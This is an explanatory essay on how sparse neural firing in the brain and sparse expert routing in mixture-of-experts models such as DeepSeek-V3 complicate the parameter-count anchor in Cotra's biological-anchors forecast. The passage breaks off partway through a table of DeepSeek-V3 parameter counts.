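# Sparse activation in brains and mixture-of-experts models as a problem for parameter-count anchors

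## What is a parameter-count anchor, and where does it assume that every parameter is used?

A parameter-count anchor is an estimate, based on the human brain, of how large an artificial neural network would have to be to match human abilities. The brain stores much of what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons, while a neural network stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Forecasters who use such an anchor treat a synapse as roughly equivalent to a parameter, then estimate how much data and computation it would take to train a network of that size.

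The comparison needs one number for the size of the network, but some networks store many more parameters than they use at each step. Suppose a language model stores a trillion parameters and uses about 3 per cent of them, or 30 billion, on each piece of text it processes. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 100 to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). The model is then 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the brain if we count all its parameters, and roughly 3,300 to 33,000 times smaller if we count only those it uses at each step. A forecaster has to pick one of these figures or give a reason for using both. The brain complicates the choice because few of its neurons fire at any given moment.

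A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A forward pass is one run of input through the network, and in a language model it produces the next token. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), where each addition or multiplication is one FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number per second. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a pass takes about two FLOP per parameter.

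A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many sub-networks (the experts), and a router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameters are all those the model stores, and the active parameters are those it uses on one token. The active fraction is active parameters divided by total parameters. At two FLOP per active parameter, the trillion-parameter model above uses about 60 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same size would use 2 trillion. For a brain, the active fraction is the share of neurons that fire within a stated time window.

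### The neural network anchor

Ajeya Cotra wrote her report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the most relevant part dates from July 2020. She asked when an AI project would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning one able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. She considered several biological quantities that might indicate how much computation that takes, including the computation of a human lifetime and of all of evolution. The neural network anchor starts from how fast the brain computes. Its three versions differ only in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Together they carry 65 per cent of the forecast's weight, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

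The forecast's median date of 2052 has held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent she had assumed. That mistake affects how quickly the requirement shrinks after 2020. The parameter count is part of the requirement itself, so it could be right or wrong regardless of later algorithmic progress.

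Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* gives the same figure as more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Cotra then raises her estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, based on her judgement of how sophisticated 2020 network designs were compared with the brain's.

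The unit also changes at this point, from FLOP per second to FLOP per subjective second, which keeps a model from counting as larger just because it runs faster. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example that a person reads three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words. A model that runs on a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times faster uses about as much computation per subjective second as the brain does.

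To convert computation into a parameter count, Cotra needs to know how much computation a network does with each parameter. She estimates this from two ranges.

One is the number of FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, which she puts at 1 to 100 for typical designs. A simple feedforward network is near the bottom of this range, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Convolutional networks perform substantially more FLOP per parameter because they apply the same small set of parameters at many positions in an image. Within any one family, the ratio stays about constant as the network grows, which lets her convert between FLOP per forward pass and parameter count. She leaves out models above 100 because most of them only process images, which makes them a poor guide to a transformative model.

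The other range is the number of forward passes per second at human speed, which Cotra puts at 0.1 to 10. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up. Typical human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and competitive gamers get close to 100, which would mean 4 to 10 passes a second if each pass were an action. She also appeals to the rate at which the brain uses its synapses. Cotra notes that researchers choose the number of passes per second when they run a model, so it is not a fixed property of the network. Some of the training runs she imagines would need thousands of passes per second.

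Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have between 10¹³ parameters (10¹⁶ divided by 1,000) and 10¹⁷ (10¹⁶ divided by 0.1).

The logarithmic midpoint of that range is 10¹⁵, but Cotra's central value is lower. Models with fewer parameters need less training data, so she expects researchers to look for designs that do more computation with each parameter. For simplicity, she divides her whole probability distribution for FLOP per subjective second by about 30, which centres the parameter count on 3×10¹⁴, or 300 trillion. She describes this as slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the human brain, though it is almost exactly the logarithmic midpoint of the range she quotes for synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

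The agreement between the parameter estimate and the synapse count is rather weak evidence that parameters and synapses correspond, because the synapse count enters early in the calculation. It comes in through the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which rests partly on counting events at synapses. The link is clearest in Cotra's estimate for mice. She goes straight from about 10¹² synapses to about 10¹² FLOP/s, assuming that mouse neurons fire about as often as human ones and that each synaptic event takes the same number of FLOP. If a brain does roughly one to ten FLOP per synapse per second, then multiplying by 10 for inferior design and dividing by 30 to get parameters will give a number near the synapse count, regardless of how synapses and parameters compare.

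### Where dense use comes in

The assumption that every parameter is used comes mainly from the range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. Cotra took that range from feedforward, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. In their standard forms these networks are dense, meaning they use every parameter in at least some arithmetic on every pass, so the ratio cannot fall much below one.

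The model that uses 3 per cent of its parameters performs about 0.06 FLOP per stored parameter per pass, some seventeen times less than the bottom of Cotra's range. Per active parameter, it performs a typical 2 FLOP. Her conversion therefore still works for estimating such a model's active parameters, but not its total parameters unless someone adjusts the ratio.

Directly after deriving the 3×10¹⁴ figure, Cotra notes in one sentence that the ratio is only a rough empirical regularity and that designers can also build models that use a small fraction of their parameters in each pass, such as Google's mixture-of-experts model GShard. She does not adjust the estimate in response.

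The report gives far more space to the opposite case, models that use more computation per parameter than usual. Cotra mentions the chess computer Deep Blue as a system with a great deal of computation and few learned parameters, and she bases a separate anchor on the idea that a transformative model might need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10⁸. Running such a model on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would mean about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. She doubts that researchers could quickly design such a model, since typical networks were nowhere near that ratio. She gives sparse models no anchor of their own and doesn't widen the range at the low end to account for them. That was defensible in July 2020, given that she had set out to extrapolate from the most expensive networks trained so far, but it is harder to defend in a forecast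 whose typical network is a mixture-of-experts model.

There is some support for measuring size by computation rather than parameter count when the two give different results. Cotra started from FLOP because she thought it more fundamental than parameter count and easier to compare across designs. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) studies how the best model size grows with the training budget in game-playing and other tasks. It similarly suggests that FLOP per forward pass may be a better measure of size when models differ greatly in FLOP per parameter, either because they reuse parameters or because they are mixtures of experts.

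The evidence behind the suggestion is indirect. The researchers enlarged networks for Procgen, a set of simple video games, either by adding more layers or by making them wider. For a given budget, the best size measured in parameters was much smaller for the deepened networks, but the two sets of results nearly agreed when size was measured in FLOP per pass. The mismatch arose because the researchers had left the network's final layer out of their counts in the depth experiments. That layer would have held between 16 and 90 per cent of the parameters while doing 2 per cent of the computation or less. This shows that a parameter count can mislead when many parameters do little of the computation. The experiments did not test a router choosing among experts, and the researchers offer the extension to mixtures of experts only as a hypothesis.

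### Firing rates are already in the calculation

Cotra's calculation already allows, at least in part, for the fact that most neurons are silent at any moment and most synapses are therefore idle. This inactivity is the basis for an obvious objection to the anchor, that it must overstate the brain.

Cotra chose 0.1 to 10 passes a second partly because each synapse in the brain carries a signal only about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters are broadly like synapses, she argues, a model should use each parameter about that often. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s also depends on these low rates, because a synapse that rarely carries a signal adds little to a count of synaptic events. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 2 events a second at each, the whole brain would have between 10¹³ and 2×10¹⁵ events a second. Reducing her estimate of 3×10¹⁴ parameters further because few neurons fire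 at once therefore risks counting the low firing rates twice.

The calculation takes only an average over time from the brain, with no information about which synapses are active together. The step from "each synapse is used 0.1 to 2 times a second" to "the model should run at a similar number of passes a second" also assumes dense use, since uses per parameter equal passes only if every pass uses every parameter. With an active fraction of 3 per cent, one pass a second uses the average parameter 0.03 times a second, which is below the lowest synapse rate in Cotra's range. To reach 0.1 to 2 uses, the model would have to make about 3 to 67 passes a second, and the upper part of that range is well beyond what she derives from reading speed or reaction time. Her different arguments about speed therefore give compatible answers for a dense model but can conflict for a sparse one.

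### From parameters to training computation

The parameter count matters to the forecast because it determines the amount of training data. Cotra's formula is:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the model's computation in FLOP per subjective second, centred on 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, centred on 3×10¹⁴. The last part, K × P^α, is a scaling law, a fitted formula that here predicts how many data points a model with P parameters needs. The constant K sets the overall level, and the exponent α determines how quickly the need for data grows with P. In a worked example that follows her estimate of the scaling behaviour, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the data points needed by about 1.74.

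H, the effective horizon length, converts data points into subjective seconds. It is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning a skill whose results take months to show. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the three versions of the anchor differ in the value they give it. The final column below multiplies the central values of F, K, P and α by each median horizon.

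| Version | Median horizon | Cotra's median training FLOP | Product of central values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 subjective seconds | 10³¹ | 2×10³² |
| Medium | 8.8 subjective hours | 3×10³⁴ | 2×10³⁵ |
| Long | 1 subjective year | 10³⁸ | 2×10³⁸ |

The simple product is about twenty times Cotra's short-horizon median but only twice her long-horizon median. She combined whole probability distributions, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians when the distributions are skewed, which may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI centres the short-horizon version on about 10³² and the long-horizon version on about 10³⁷. Even published summaries of the same estimates therefore differ by a factor of ten, so all of these totals are rough.

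Later experiments support the general form of H but complicate it. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the strategy game Dota 2 as on a toy task of recognising handwritten digits, so it is realistic for the multiplier to vary enormously between tasks. When the researchers artificially lengthened the toy task's horizon, the data required was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. A commenter in the forum discussion *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws* infers that training should take less compute than strict proportionality would imply, though rare rewards could push the requirement back up.

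Cotra's worked example also shows how closely F and P are tied together in her framework. She estimates that training a model to pick up a new video game as quickly as a person does would take 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at her 2020 prices. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3×10⁹ parameters. The printed calculation, however, raises the computation figure, 10¹¹, to the power 0.8 where it should use the parameter count, which would give about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. This is probably a misprint, since her stated answer fits 3×10⁹.

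For a dense model of a given design and speed, F and P rise in proportion. Doubling the network's size multiplies training computation by about 3.5, because each data point takes twice the computation and training uses 1.74 times as much data. In a mixture-of-experts model, F depends on the number of active parameters, since only those are used in the computation. The formula doesn't specify whether P should count only the active parameters or all the parameters the model stores.

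## How much of the brain is active at once?

Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain at once, so researchers estimate the active fraction indirectly. One way is to work from the brain's energy supply. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, or action potentials, which use energy, so the supply limits how many the brain can produce. The other way is to record from a sample of neurons and generalise. The average firing rates from the two methods can differ by a factor of ten or more. Even at a single agreed rate, the active fraction varies greatly with the length of time over which researchers count spikes.

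### What the brain can afford

During a spike, sodium ions rush into the neuron and potassium ions flow out. Molecular pumps then move them back using ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter (mostly glutamate in the cortex), which lets more sodium into the receiving neuron. The energy needed for one spike therefore includes energy used in thousands of other cells.

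Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for rodents. They calculated that at least 2.88×10⁸ sodium ions must enter a neuron to start a spike and carry it along the cell's branches. They multiplied this by four because sodium and potassium currents overlap and partly cancel. The pump uses one ATP per three sodium ions, which gave 3.84×10⁸ ATP per spike. Assuming that neurons fire 4 times a second on average, and including synapses and resting energy use, they calculated a total of 3.29×10⁹ ATP per neuron per second, or 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute, according to *Specific energy usage in neocortex*, an entry in the biology database BioNumbers.

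Attwell and Laughlin estimated how a rodent brain would divide its signalling energy if each neuron fired 4 spikes a second. Spikes would use 47 per cent, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34 per cent, and keeping neurons at their resting voltage 13 per cent. Measured energy use in rat cortex, 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, is enough to sustain that rate. This doesn't show that neurons fire that often, because Attwell and Laughlin assumed the rate. They also predicted that the brain would save energy by using codes in which at most 15 per cent of neurons are active at once.

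Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did this calculation in reverse for humans. He started with the energy the neocortex consumes, subtracted the energy used for everything other than spikes, and estimated how many spikes the remainder could support.

| Step in Lennie's calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| ATP used by the neocortex | 3.4×10²¹ per minute |
| Used by the sodium-potassium pump (about half) | 1.7×10²¹ per minute |
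| Used by the pump to maintain resting voltages | 1.3×10²¹ per minute |
| Left for spikes | 3.9×10²⁰ per minute |
| Pump's cost for one spike | 2.2×10⁹ ATP |
| Neurons in the neocortex | 1.9×10¹⁰ |
| Affordable average rate | 0.16 spikes per neuron per second |

The first figure comes from brain scans of glucose use, and the second from experiments in which a drug switched off the pump. To estimate the energy used by a spike, Lennie scaled up the rodent figures to fit a human neuron with about 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon (the fibre that carries its output) within the cortex. This gave 2.4×10⁹ ATP molecules per human spike, 3.3 times the figure for a rat. Lennie uses 2.2×10⁹ elsewhere, which is consistent because the larger figure includes the 9 per cent of the energy that goes on releasing and recycling transmitter. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing*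 (2015), which goes through the calculation, treats the difference as a small error.

An average of 0.16 spikes a second is one spike every six seconds. Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster, so most of the others must be nearly silent. Lennie counted 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. If every other neuron were completely silent, the available energy would support strong signals in only 1 neuron in 312, or about 0.3 per cent. This is the basis of the often repeated claim that about 1 per cent of the cortex can be active at once. Lennie wrote "possibly to fewer than 1%", referring to neurons firing strongly. Many more could fire an occasional spike.

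The estimate of 0.16 spikes a second is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting voltages took 10 per cent less energy than Lennie estimated, a third more energy would be available for spikes. In his supplementary calculations, lowering the pump's share of energy from 50 to 40 per cent cuts the rate to 0.02, while taking the highest published value for glucose use raises it to 0.51. His conclusion that no individual source of error has a large effect therefore seems generous. When he set several uncertain quantities to fairly extreme values that all favoured more firing, he got 0.94 spikes a second.

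Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is far below the 4 assumed for rodents because he reserves half of the energy for other purposes and assumes that firing a spike and maintaining the resting voltage both take more energy in human neurons. The gap isn't due to human neurons having less energy. His totals imply about 3×10⁹ ATP per human neuron per second for all purposes, close to what a rodent neuron was estimated to use on signalling alone. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reports that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A fixed budget is compatible with spikes that use more energy and occur less often, but it also means that the extreme human figure depends heavily on scaling up rodent anatomy.

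### The objection from squid

Lennie took the factor of four for overlapping currents from the same source as the rodent figures, but it was originally measured in the squid giant axon. Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, call his estimate incorrect because spikes in warm-blooded animals use energy much more efficiently than those in the squid axon.

*Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* (Yu, Hill and McCormick, 2012) traced most of the difference to temperature. The squid result was for 18°C, and at that temperature the paper's computer model of a cortical axon also showed sodium entry of about four times the minimum. At 37°C, the model's figure fell to 1.41 times, because warmth makes the sodium channels shut faster, so less sodium enters while potassium is leaving. Recordings from mammalian axons at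 body temperature gave a factor of about 1.3. The paper concluded that spikes might use as little as a third of the energy earlier calculations had suggested, which would allow a significantly higher average firing rate.

Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the rodent energy budget with a factor of 1.24. The energy used by spikes fell by 69 per cent, and their share of signalling energy fell from 47 to 21 per cent. Total signalling energy fell by only 32 per cent, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles per gram per minute, because the correction does not change the energy used to receive signals.

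The same is true of Lennie's estimate. In his budget, the neurons that receive a spike use 52 per cent of its energy, and carrying it along the sending cell uses about 39 per cent. Applying the 1.24 factor to the sending cell's part alone reduces the pump's energy use from 2.2×10⁹ to about 1.6×10⁹ ATP per spike. The average rate that the energy supply can sustain then rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes a second, and the share of neurons that can fire strongly rises from 1 in 312 to about 1 in 230. The objection is right about the biology, but it changes the result by only about 40 per cent. Lennie's other uncertainties matter more. Combining his extreme settings with the correction would raise the sustainable average above one spike a second.

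Other energy-based estimates also come out around one spike a second per neuron. AI Impacts calculates that even if essentially all of the brain's energy went on signalling, Lennie's figure would be too low by only a factor of eight, and considers an average much above one spike a second unlikely. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) make a rough whole-brain estimate in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*. They divide 10 watts among 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synapse per spike, and get about one spike a second. They rounded every input to a power of ten, so the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.

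### What electrodes find, and what they miss

Recordings usually give higher averages than Lennie's estimate for humans. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes rates of 0.15 to 16 spikes a second, with means of 1.5 to 4, in a discussion based largely on rodents. For barrel cortex, which processes touch from a rodent's whiskers, Howarth and colleagues cite an average of 3.8 spikes a second during sleep and 7.8 while the animal ran through a textured environment. Lennie reports a mean of 3 a second from 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques looking at uniform light. The rodent figures don't directly contradict his human estimate, because a spike uses less energy in a rodent, but the monkey figure is nearly twenty times that estimate.

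Part of the explanation is how experimenters find neurons. An extracellular electrode sits outside the cell and picks up the voltage changes that nearby spikes cause, so it misses cells that don't fire. A cell that fires only twice in a session gives too little data to separate it from its neighbours. Experimenters also tend to move an electrode until they find a clear signal. Lennie argues that spontaneously active cells in the visual cortex are probably overrepresented in most studies because they are easy to find.

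The bias can be large. If a tenth of the neurons in a region fire nine times a second and the rest fire once every nine seconds, the true average is one spike a second, but an electrode that detects only the faster-firing neurons would give an average of nine.

Something similar may happen in recordings from human patients. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* reports that the cells researchers typically record in patients fire tens to hundreds of times a second. It infers from the energy budget that the average must be below one spike a second, and that most of the remaining cells may fire only a few times a minute or less. This is plausible, but it is not independent evidence for the energy budget, because the rarely firing cells are inferred from that budget.

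With other methods, an experimenter can find a quiet cell without waiting for it to fire, either by attaching a fine glass pipette to the cell's membrane or by filling many cells with a dye that brightens when calcium enters them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues show an example of the second method, calcium imaging, in which few cells are active in a slice of mouse frontal cortex. The example illustrates sparse firing well, but a slice receives no sensory input, so it provides little evidence about how many cells would be active in a behaving animal.

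Firing also varies across the brain. Zhou and colleagues note that neurons in higher cortical areas spike much less than those close to the senses. Some variation between cell types would also make sense, given differences in their energy use. Howarth and colleagues expect the star-shaped cells in layer 4 of the cortex to use less energy than pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, because the star-shaped cells have shorter branches.

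Visual cortex is among the most metabolically active areas of the brain, so other regions probably have no larger share of neurons working at once. Its glucose use rises by about 50 per cent when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculates that the increase could supply enough energy for 1 neuron in 63 to fire at 50 spikes a second, or 1 in 25 if the neurons were already firing at 3 a second. He considers the lower share more likely, and says that David Heeger and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing spike recordings with brain imaging.

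The whole cortex could not sustain this level of activity at once. The brain's total energy use barely changes with normal mental activity, so when firing increases in one area, it has to decrease in another. If 3 per cent of neurons in the active regions fired strongly, only about a tenth of the cortex could be active. The fraction of neurons active in a busy region is therefore a poor guide to the fraction active across the whole brain.

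### Most neurons are in the cerebellum

The neocortex contains about 19 billion of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Most of the others are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement. Granule cells send signals to much larger Purkinje cells, which provide the output of the cerebellar cortex. To divide up the energy budget, Howarth and colleagues use a theoretical account in which granule cells convert incoming signals into a sparse code, with few cells active for any given input.

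Granule cells may fire less sparsely than this suggests, though the evidence is thin. Howarth and colleagues used an average of 3 spikes a second, which they call an estimate because the literature had no good measurement as of 2012. At that rate, if spikes were timed randomly, about a quarter of granule cells would fire in any 100 milliseconds.

The energy argument for sparse firing is also much weaker for granule cells. A granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs, and the researchers estimate that it uses 71 per cent of its signalling energy to maintain its resting voltage and 10 per cent on spikes. Doubling the rate from 3 to 6 spikes a second would raise the signalling energy of the rat's cerebellar cortex by 17 per cent. (They print 1.1 per cent for an increase of one spike a second, but their absolute figures of 0.7 out of 12.8 micromoles imply more than 5 per cent.) One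 extra spike per second in every granule cell would therefore add about 4 per cent to the cerebellar cortex's measured energy use. In the human neocortex, one extra spike per second in every neuron would add about 60 per cent, even after the squid correction. Although this compares a rat with a human, the difference is large enough to make energy a weak reason to expect silent granule cells.

If granule cells do average 3 spikes a second, they dominate the average over all the brain's neurons. Treating every neuron outside the neocortex as a granule cell gives a mean of about 2.4 spikes a second, even with the neocortex at only 0.22. But neocortical neurons have about 3.3×10¹⁴ synapses in total, at 17,500 each, while all the granule cells together would receive less than a thousandth as many. The connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells add many more, but weighting by synapses should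 still give the neocortex much more weight than its share of neurons.

### Active within what period?

A rate in spikes per second isn't yet an active fraction. To convert it, one has to choose a time window and make an assumption about timing. If a neuron fires at random moments with an average rate *r*, the probability that it fires at least once in a window of length *T* is:

**Active fraction = 1 − e^(−rT)**

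At one spike a second, the formula gives 0.1 per cent of neurons active in a window of 1 millisecond, 9.5 per cent in 100 milliseconds and 63 per cent in a second. The table gives results for several of the rates above. Its last row uses the uneven population from the electrode example, in which a tenth of the neurons fire nine times a second and the rest fire once every nine seconds.

| Average spikes per second | Within 1 ms | Within 100 ms | Within 1 s |
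|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (Lennie's estimate) | 0.016% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.22 (after the squid correction) | 0.022% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 4 (assumed for rodents) | 0.4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1, with uneven rates | 0.1% | 6.9% | 20% |

Zhou, Gao and colleagues use a window of 1 millisecond, based on how quickly a neuron responds to an input, and describe the brain as roughly 99.9 per cent sparse, which is correct for that window. Over a tenth of a second, which is closer to human reaction time, nearly one neuron in ten would fire at the same average rate. The choice of window can change the active fraction by a factor of several hundred, far more than the squid correction does.

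Skewed firing rates make no noticeable difference to the active fraction at 1 millisecond, because hardly any neuron fires twice in that time and nearly every spike comes from a different cell. In longer windows, busy neurons fire repeatedly but count only once, and the many quiet neurons add few cells to the total. Skew therefore lowers the active fraction for a full second from 63 to 20 per cent in the example. Firing in bursts has a similar effect.

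Lennie's figure of 1 in 312 is the extreme case, in which about 0.3 per cent of neurons fire at 50 spikes a second for a full second and the rest are silent. The same energy could support evenly spread firing that reaches 15 per cent of neurons in that second. Both patterns average 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. The energy budget limits the total number of spikes, but recordings are needed to show how the brain distributes them.

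The set of active neurons also changes over time. At 0.16 spikes a second, the average neuron fires about 14,000 times a day. Even if few neurons fire at any moment, almost all of them fire over a long enough period, unless some are permanently silent.

### Neurons that fire and synapses that transmit

The parameter-count anchor compares parameters with synapses, but a synapse can be inactive even when the neuron before it fires, because the spike often fails to release any transmitter. Lennie assumed a failure rate of 50 per cent, although he cites measurements below 20 per cent near body temperature when spikes are infrequent. This assumption has a fairly small effect on his energy budget, which allows a firing rate of 0.12 spikes per second at 20 per cent failure and 0.24 at 80 per cent. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* derives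 a release probability of 0.45 for rat visual cortex from energy data, compared with 0.25 assumed in an earlier estimate, and stresses that the true value varies greatly over time and with the input.

With half of all spikes failing to trigger a transmission, Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second gives about 0.08 transmissions per synapse per second. The corrected rate of 0.22 gives 0.11, close to the bottom of Cotra's range of 0.1 to 2. At either rate, only about 1 per cent of cortical synapses would transmit anything in a given 100 milliseconds.

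Some synapses may transmit nothing for much longer. Howarth and colleagues assume, based on earlier experiments, that 85 per cent of the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells are silent after learning. An anatomical count would include these synapses because they exist physically, but either they release no transmitter or the receiving side lacks the receptors to respond.

A neuron that isn't firing may still be receiving many signals. If the average cortical neuron has 17,500 input synapses, each getting a spike 0.16 times a second, and half of those spikes fail to transmit a signal, the neuron receives about 1,400 signals a second while firing only once every six seconds. In any given millisecond, a typical cortical neuron therefore receives one or two signals, while fewer than one neuron in a thousand fires. Some inputs excite the neuron and others inhibit it, and their combined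 effect determines whether it fires. In the corrected rodent energy budget, responding to glutamate takes 50 per cent of the cortex's signalling energy, more than twice as much as the spikes.

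## How does a mixture-of-experts model store more parameters than it uses?

A mixture-of-experts model can leave most of its parameters idle because a router chooses which experts process each token. For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

### One token in one layer

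DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which 61 layers adjust in turn. Each layer begins with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. If "river" came shortly before "bank", attention can shift the numbers for "bank" towards the riverside meaning and away from the financial one. Attention uses all its parameters on every token.

The list then goes through a feedforward network, which works on each token separately. In a dense model this is one large network, and DeepSeek-V3 has a network of that kind in its first three layers. The other 58 layers each have 256 small networks, the routed experts, and one shared expert that runs on every token. In these layers, the calculation goes as follows:

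1. The router stores 7,168 numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies them by the token's numbers, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert reduces the token's list to 2,048 intermediate values, then turns these back into a list of 7,168 numbers.
4. The layer gives each expert a weight, which is the expert's score divided by the sum of the eight scores. If only two experts ran, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights would be two thirds and one third.
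5. The layer adds the weighted outputs and the shared expert's output to the token's original list.

If *u* is the token's list after attention, *S* the shared expert, *E*₁ to *E*₈ the selected experts and *g*₁ to *g*₈ their weights, the result is:

**Output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)**

The other 248 experts have a weight of zero. Running them and multiplying their outputs by zero would give the same result, so the computer skips them. Their parameters still take up memory, because the model may use them for the next token.

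Each layer has its own router and experts. Over the whole forward pass, a token goes through 464 of the model's 14,848 routed experts.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The experts it selects early in training learn more, so the router becomes more likely to select them again, and the rest learn very little. Engineers call this routing collapse, and it would waste most of the stored parameters.

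Uneven routing also slows the computation. During training, DeepSeek divided the experts among 64 graphics processors (GPUs) in eight machines. The other GPUs would have had to wait for any GPU with a heavily used expert.

The usual remedy for uneven use of experts is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the model's training error when some experts get many more tokens than others. A large penalty makes the model worse because the router has to pass over suitable experts to balance the load. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on giving each expert a bias, a small number that the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top eight. After every training step, the training program slightly lowered the biases of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

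The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight they get. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.60 and 0.57 are candidates for the last of the eight places. If the first has a bias of −0.05 and the second has none, the layer selects the second, because 0.57 is higher than the first's adjusted score of 0.55. It then calculates the second expert's weight from its original score of 0.57.

DeepSeek also added a very small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text, and it limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight machines. Both measures influence which experts the router selects. Some earlier systems dropped tokens when an expert was full, meaning that those tokens skipped the expert. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the load stayed balanced enough that the model dropped no tokens.

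Researchers are still working on balancing. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) connects the problem to the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of the Muon optimiser to train its model Kimi K2.

### From a few large experts to many small ones

The *'MoE NN' directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net, lists work on deep mixtures of experts from as early as 2013. The modern form dates from 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced a sparsely gated layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. Google's GShard brought it to large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in 2020. Switch Transformer simplified the routing in 2021 by sending each token to one expert, and it scaled to more than a trillion parameters.

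These early models had fairly large experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) divided them into smaller ones. Its 2-billion-parameter model has 63 routed experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, each a quarter of the size of a standard feedforward network. The shared expert and seven of the routed experts run on each token. A more traditional layer might have 16 full-size experts and run two of them on each token.

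Both layers use an eighth of their expert parameters on each token. There are 120 ways to choose two experts from 16, compared with about 553 million ways to choose seven from 63. The smaller experts therefore allow many more combinations for the same amount of computation.

A shared expert is optional. DeepSeek included one so that the routed experts would not all have to learn the same common knowledge. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B runs 8 of 128 small experts and has no shared expert.

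More recently, developers have increased the number of experts without running more of them on each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with 384 routed experts per layer that still runs only eight. Moonshot based this choice on small experiments in which adding experts lowered prediction error without increasing computation. Kimi K2 stores about 1.5 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but uses slightly fewer on each token, partly because Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel.

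### Where DeepSeek-V3's parameters are

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) lists the number of parameters in each component of a DeepSeek-V3 layer. Multiplying these by the number of layers gives the following totals, in billions.

| Component | Stored | Used on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
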